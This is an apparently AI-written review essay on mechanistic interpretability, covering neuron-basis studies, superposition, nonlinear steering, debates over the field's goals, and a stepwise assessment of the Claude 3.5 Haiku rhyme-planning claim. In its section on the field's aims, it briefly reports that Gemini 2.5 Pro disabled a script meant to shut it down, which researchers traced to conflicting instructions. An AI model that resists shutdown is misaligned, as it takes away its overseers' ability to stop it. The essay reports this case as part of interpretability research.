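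### Predicting what a neuron does

Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata's at the company Goodfire made the claim easier to test. Their paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), names three results that would have counted against neurons: that neurons rarely play an identifiable role, that they respond strongly to inputs no short description covers, or that their descriptions are too vague to predict when they fire.

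They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

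Random text is an easy comparison, so the 95% is not very impressive. A harder test was to write new text from the description. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. A description that merely fitted the top examples would be unlikely to produce such text.

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total:

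| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire test had also left untouched a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai had yet to test. But it means that someone who could read every neuron would still have to read hundreds of thousands for each token a large model processes.

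The choice of text to study also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field set out to anticipate problematic behaviour in novel situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not predict it in those situations.

### What a neuron adds

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

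In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector, so if that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired, even if the text called for only one. Superposition relies on few features being active together, but that would not make these double additions rare. The finding therefore counts against unrelated mixtures, provided that the tool used to read the vectors does not miss one of the two concepts in a mixture.

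They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact is still spread across neurons, so making a model get it wrong usually requires changing many of them. But these neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can interpret them.

### Refuted, narrowed or redefined

Together, these results come close to refuting the claim that neurons in modern language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures, though they do not show that the earlier measurements were wrong. The median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but that was in a one-layer model, and Cammarata credits the change to both newer models and better tools.

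*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) narrows the superposition hypothesis rather than refuting it. Linsefors still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not everywhere, because the stream has more need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Counting the neurons in GPT-2 Small supports this. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, and all 36,864 write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If most of these neurons have a distinct job, their directions must overlap in the stream. The neurons' output vectors might then serve as a ready-made dictionary for the stream, which researchers could test against an SAE's dictionary.

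Part of the disagreement is about what to call a feature. The "John" neuron responds to both software and scripture, which makes it polysemantic by the old definition, but it has a single function by the new one. Tigges and colleagues make this change openly, treating a neuron's computational function as primary and the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. The redefinition led to new predictions about interventions, so it is more than a rescue. But the share of neurons with one function measures something different from the share with one meaning, so a rise from the second figure to the first does not measure progress.

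Neurons have so far had mixed results in practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, a better result than SAEs had on Sonnet 4.5.

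### A challenge to directions

Separate results challenge the linear part of the core. If the strength of a feature is the length of a step in its direction, a longer step should produce more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one.

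This result does not quite force researchers to start over, though it may appear to. Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd effects, and they may push the model into states it never normally reaches, as the patch that switched on a dormant path did. The result shows that a model's response to a direction need not be linear, but it leaves open whether the directions the model itself uses behave this way. Anyone who defends linearity on these grounds should predict that a direction found in ordinary activations keeps its meaning at every strength the model normally produces.

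### What should the field aim for?

The same record has led researchers to very different conclusions about the field. Nanda and colleagues have given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They now choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards something they care about, and try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

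They have said they would change their minds if a method, however complex, verifiably worked on an important task where simpler ones fall short. They don't count a lower reconstruction error as this kind of success, but they do count a correct prediction about an intervention, so their pragmatism still leaves room for testing mechanisms.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of full understanding. Gao argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail, and that this knowledge is more likely to carry over to future systems. Gao compares seeking this understanding to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits in specially trained sparse models that use about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. By comparison, the heads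 of the indirect-object circuit have a total of 1,664 channels.

That comparison favors the new circuits, since Gao's group trained the models to be simple, and Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to interpret. Gao also admits that the strongest metrics anyone can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao reports this failure openly instead of changing the metric to hide it, but names no result that would end the effort, and says that full understanding might be impossible. A reply to the post argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if the aim is only a more reliable partial account, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic aim. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018, which would be a reasonable milestone. If the strong metrics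 stayed at zero even for a model that small, the larger aim would be much harder to defend.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that years of work have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because the research wrongly assumes that people can reduce such complex systems to mechanisms simple enough to grasp. The disappointing results with SAEs fit this view, but they fit equally well with the view that SAEs were the wrong tool. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies by citing practical gains, such as better model architectures that followed from the discovery of induction heads. These gains show that the research has been useful, but not that it can explain a large model's behaviour.

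The work on Sonnet 4.5 would not settle the matter either, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour with only a partial understanding of its internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have more reason to reconsider if a mechanistic account of a large model predicted a previously unseen failure that other methods had missed with the same time and budget.

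## Assessing one published explanation from start to finish

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight language model, writes rhyming verse. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They concluded that before Haiku began the second line, it already represented words that could end it. At least four later studies have looked for the same thing in other models, so there is enough evidence to assess this explanation at every step.

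### The claim and its parts

"Haiku chooses its rhyme in advance" is too vague to test. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful, and their claim about rhyming poems has four parts:

1. At the line break, before the second line begins, the model represents words that could end the line.
2. These representations influence which word does end it.
3. They also influence the words in between, so that the line leads up to its ending.
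4. The model often does this.

None of these parts requires the model to have settled on one word. In the carrot couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call the second part forward planning and the third backward planning, and count a model as planning only if it does both. For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model could write the "is" in between without representing "Austin".

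The main rival explanation is that the model improvises, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyming word only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this.

### A replacement model and a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the instrument. Its main component is a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the model's MLP layers. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from what enters the layer. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer *l*,

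*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*W*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ.

Here *x*ₗ is the residual stream, *a*ₗ lists the strengths of the layer's features, and *D*ₖₗ holds the directions that features in layer *k* add to layer *l*. Training reduces the sum of the error in *ŷ*ₗ and a penalty for active features, so the transcoder depends on the same assumptions as the SAE, that features are linear and sparse. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

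Substituting these features for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original answered with more than 80% confidence, so the remaining ones were fairly hard.

To study a single prompt, they correct the replacement model by adding error terms that make up for whatever the features miss and by freezing the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

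Freezing the attention patterns also makes the features' effects on one another additive. In an invented example, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "rabbit" feature has a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2 to the "rabbit" feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

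### What the instrument can miss

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that information about "grab it" reached the line break but not why an attention head moved it there. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, adds that a graph traces one prompt and does not directly reveal a general algorithm, and that error terms often take up so much of a graph that researchers can't follow the important steps. Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models and got generally sensible graphs, though these included some parts that nobody could interpret.

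Cross-layer features can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network with a known mechanism, in which the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. The rhyme explanation does contain a chain, from the sound to the candidate words to the last word, so this fault would be more likely to omit a step than to add a false one.

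People labelled each feature by hand, based on the texts that activated it most and the words it promoted. They also grouped the features by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not regroup features to fit the results. But they do not report precision or recall for the "rabbit" label.

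The "rabbit" features might be active at the line break because the first line mentions a carrot, which people associate with rabbits, whether or not a rhyme is due. The experiment did not rule this out, although the "habit" features are evidence against it, because habits have nothing to do with carrots. A direct test would keep the carrot and change the rhyme, for instance with "He saw a carrot and ate it with bread". If the "rabbit" features stay equally active, they reflect the carrot.

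Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample. A reader should therefore give the carrot graph little weight by itself and look mainly at the experiments that followed it.

### The interventions and their success rates

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. This control shows that the feature does not simply make "green" more likely wherever they add it.

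To test the third part of the claim, they made a graph for the word "like". It showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording at this point to suit "habit". They also generated 500 whole lines for each experiment and found that the line's structure changed with the planned word.

The broadest test used 25 randomly chosen poems. Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or the "green" feature at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is 17.5, this presumably means 35 of 50 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. Because the poems were chosen at random, the figure does not depend on the selection of good graphs. However, one of the lines they print as a success for "rabbit"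 ends in "hare", so the rule for counting successes is unclear.

This test shows what the model does with a planned word that researchers supply. To find out what it normally does, researchers have to suppress the words it represents on its own, and Lindsey and colleagues give no success rate for this suppression across poems. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

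### Looking for the same mechanism in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the Haiku result because Anthropic does not release the model. Studies of other models can show which other mechanisms produce rhymes and which tests tell them apart, but they cannot refute a claim about Haiku.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their test counted an SAE latent as planning for "habit" if it promoted that word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one later word and removed "habit" from the line. No latent met all these conditions. The latents that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, which suggests improvisation. But the test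 can detect only a planned word, so a model that had prepared only a sound would fail it.

Maar and colleagues looked for rhyme sounds in the activations of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then took the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They concluded that planning is universal.

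However, steering at the last word of the first line cannot distinguish planning from looking back. It would also change the rhyme in a model that writes the next line without a plan and looks back at that word only when it needs to rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two by patching the rhyme word and the line break separately. For example, they took activations from a line ending in "fear", pasted them into a run on the same line ending in "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". These are the results for four of their 14 models:

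| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break around layer 30, and the second line then depends on it. Patching five attention heads reproduced about 90% of the effect, while patching random heads did nothing. The other models keep using information from the rhyme word itself. Probes could still read the rhyme from the line break in the largest model of every family, so a researcher using only probes would have reported planning in all three families.

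Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B. Of their other models, only Gemma 2 9B showed a pronounced effect at that position. So something like the first half of the Haiku explanation seems true of at least two open models, although these tests concerned rhyming sounds, not particular words.

The evidence on backward planning is more mixed. Maar and colleagues gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to fill in the ending. If the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the model should find it again more often than chance, and all 23 models did. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model used it about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. But when they kept steering and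 asked for only the last word, the model produced the new rhyme as often after its original words as after words it had written while being steered, so the new words apparently did not lead up to the new rhyme.

These results may be compatible, because Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on during the last step, which could have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Models may also prepare only for the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the rhyme's influence to two attention heads, which usually affect the wording only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for a particular rhyme word that led Qwen3 models to write whole phrases such as "in the night". They also found clear backward planning over a single word. Qwen3 14B represents "accountant" before it writes "an", and removing the features for "accountant" makes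 "an" less likely.

The Qwen3 study is not fully independent of the original, since Ameisen was a lead author of both Anthropic papers.

### A verdict for each part

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku represents possible last words at the line break | Supported for the carrot couplet | Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active there, though nobody has ruled out the influence of "carrot" on the first |
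| They influence the last word | Supported | Suppressing "rabbit" led to "habit", and added words ended the line in 70% of trials on random poems |
| They influence the words in between | Partly supported | The wording changed in the examples, but nobody counted how often it led up to the planned word |
| The model often does this | Partly supported | About half of an unstated number of poems had such features |

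It is untested whether Haiku also uses information from "grab it" as it finishes the line. Lindsey and colleagues moved the word features between positions, but they did not report patching the rhyme word itself, which Ma and Rui did.

The third part is the weakest, and the printed examples are mixed evidence for it. With "rabbit" added, one line became "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where the wording plainly prepares for the ending. With "green" added, another became "who tried to be helpful and green", an ending few readers would guess from the words before it.

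The easiest way to improve the evidence is to apply Maar and colleagues' fill-in test to lines that Anthropic has already generated, which requires no access to Haiku's activations. A researcher would remove the first line and the last word, have a language model complete what is left, and count how often it supplies "rabbit" or "green". They would do the same with the lines Haiku wrote without the added feature. If the model supplies the word no more often for the lines written with the feature, then the feature changed the ending without making the rest of the line lead up to it.

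The same lines could also help test whether adding a "rabbit" feature simply makes the model write about rabbits. If so, the word should often appear in the middle of the line, and anyone with the lines could count how often it does.

### What a paper should report

Some of this assessment relies on guesses that a sentence in the paper would have made unnecessary. Lindsey and colleagues do not say how many poems "about half" is based on, how many trials the 70% is based on, or whether they counted "hare" as "rabbit".

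*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a workflow that would supply such details. The researcher first declares the task (its queries, admissible explanations and measure of error). They then report how much error remains and how uncertain that figure is, and test the result against null models. The paper also distinguishes four ways in which a finding can go wrong, and each applies to the rhyme claim:

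- **Estimation error.** The result could change with another sample. The 70% has no margin of error, and 25 poems leave a wide one.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. The error terms in the carrot graph would show how much the features left out.
- **Non-identifiability.** Planning and looking back fit equally well when a researcher steers only at the rhyme word.
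- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** Adding a word measures what the model can do with a plan, while the claim is about plans it makes itself.

A random network cannot write a couplet, so a better null here is the same first line placed in a passage of prose, where no rhyme is expected.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for guidelines that an outside auditor could apply in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Their example is the dispute over matrices and cosets. Both accounts had passed peer review, and in their view a third paper was needed to show that each was partly right. Each of their sample guidelines pairs a pitfall that earlier critics described with a check for it. To guard against cherry-picking, for example, researchers should test random or complete sets of data and report the failures. They should also check a feature's recall before claiming that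 it represents a concept, and try several sets of prompts when patching activations.

These are only illustrations, and Lan and colleagues propose that the field write the real guidelines on a shared platform, where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit in a paper. Practices that proved useful would become guidelines once experts had checked them, and would stay open to revision. An auditing system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, which would fill the gap that Lin and Liu found in their audit. Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as MIAME, which sets out the minimum that biologists must report about a microarray experiment.

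They also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The rhyme study, for example, would satisfy a guideline that requires interventions, although it gives no success rate for the intervention that matters most to its claim. Guidelines should therefore require researchers to state which part of the claim each intervention tests.

### Interpretation as evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives another reason to demand these details. Developers mostly judge models by their outputs, but two models can produce the same outputs by different means, and one may be much more likely to fail on new inputs. The paper argues that an explanation can evaluate a model in a way that a test score cannot, if the explanation is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

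Its clearest example is a set of test questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because the questions contained accidental clues. Researchers discovered this by experimenting with the inputs. In principle, a reliable method for reading the model's reasoning could have revealed the shortcut directly.

Each of the three requirements has a different use. Developers can use a falsifiable claim about the cause of an error to decide what to change and predict the result. Reproducibility matters when the outputs look fine, because a suspicious mechanism that appears in only one analysis may be noise. The paper cites a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Developers could use a predictive explanation to write difficult test cases before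 releasing a model.

Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B can both complete rhyming couplets, but only Gemma relies on information at the line break. Someone who wanted to monitor the models' plans would have to look in a different place in each, and could not learn this from their poems. The rhyme explanation cannot yet be used to evaluate Claude Haiku, because it does not predict in which poems the model will plan.

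### What the standards cost

Checks of this kind take time and computing power. Each null or rival explanation requires another round of experiments, and a shared platform needs people to read and answer what others post. Careful replication also gets less credit than a new finding, which is partly why Lan and colleagues want somewhere to publish it.

Strict standards could also discourage exploration. Lindsey and colleagues defend working with as few prior assumptions as possible, and the rhyme study supports them. They expected improvisation, but an exploratory graph led them to the line break. If they had run only tests designed in advance, they might have rejected improvisation without learning where to look instead. Lan and colleagues agree that a young field benefits from being free-form. They want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and they say nobody should trust an auditing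 system until people have tested it in practice.

Much of the time and expense goes into building the instrument rather than running the checks. Maar and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on an expensive processor. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels before the interventions with almost no extra effort, and they could have reported the number of poems in a few words. Ma and Rui's main comparison needed five pairs of prompts, 20 samples for each condition and no additional training, so a small group could run it before describing a result as planning.
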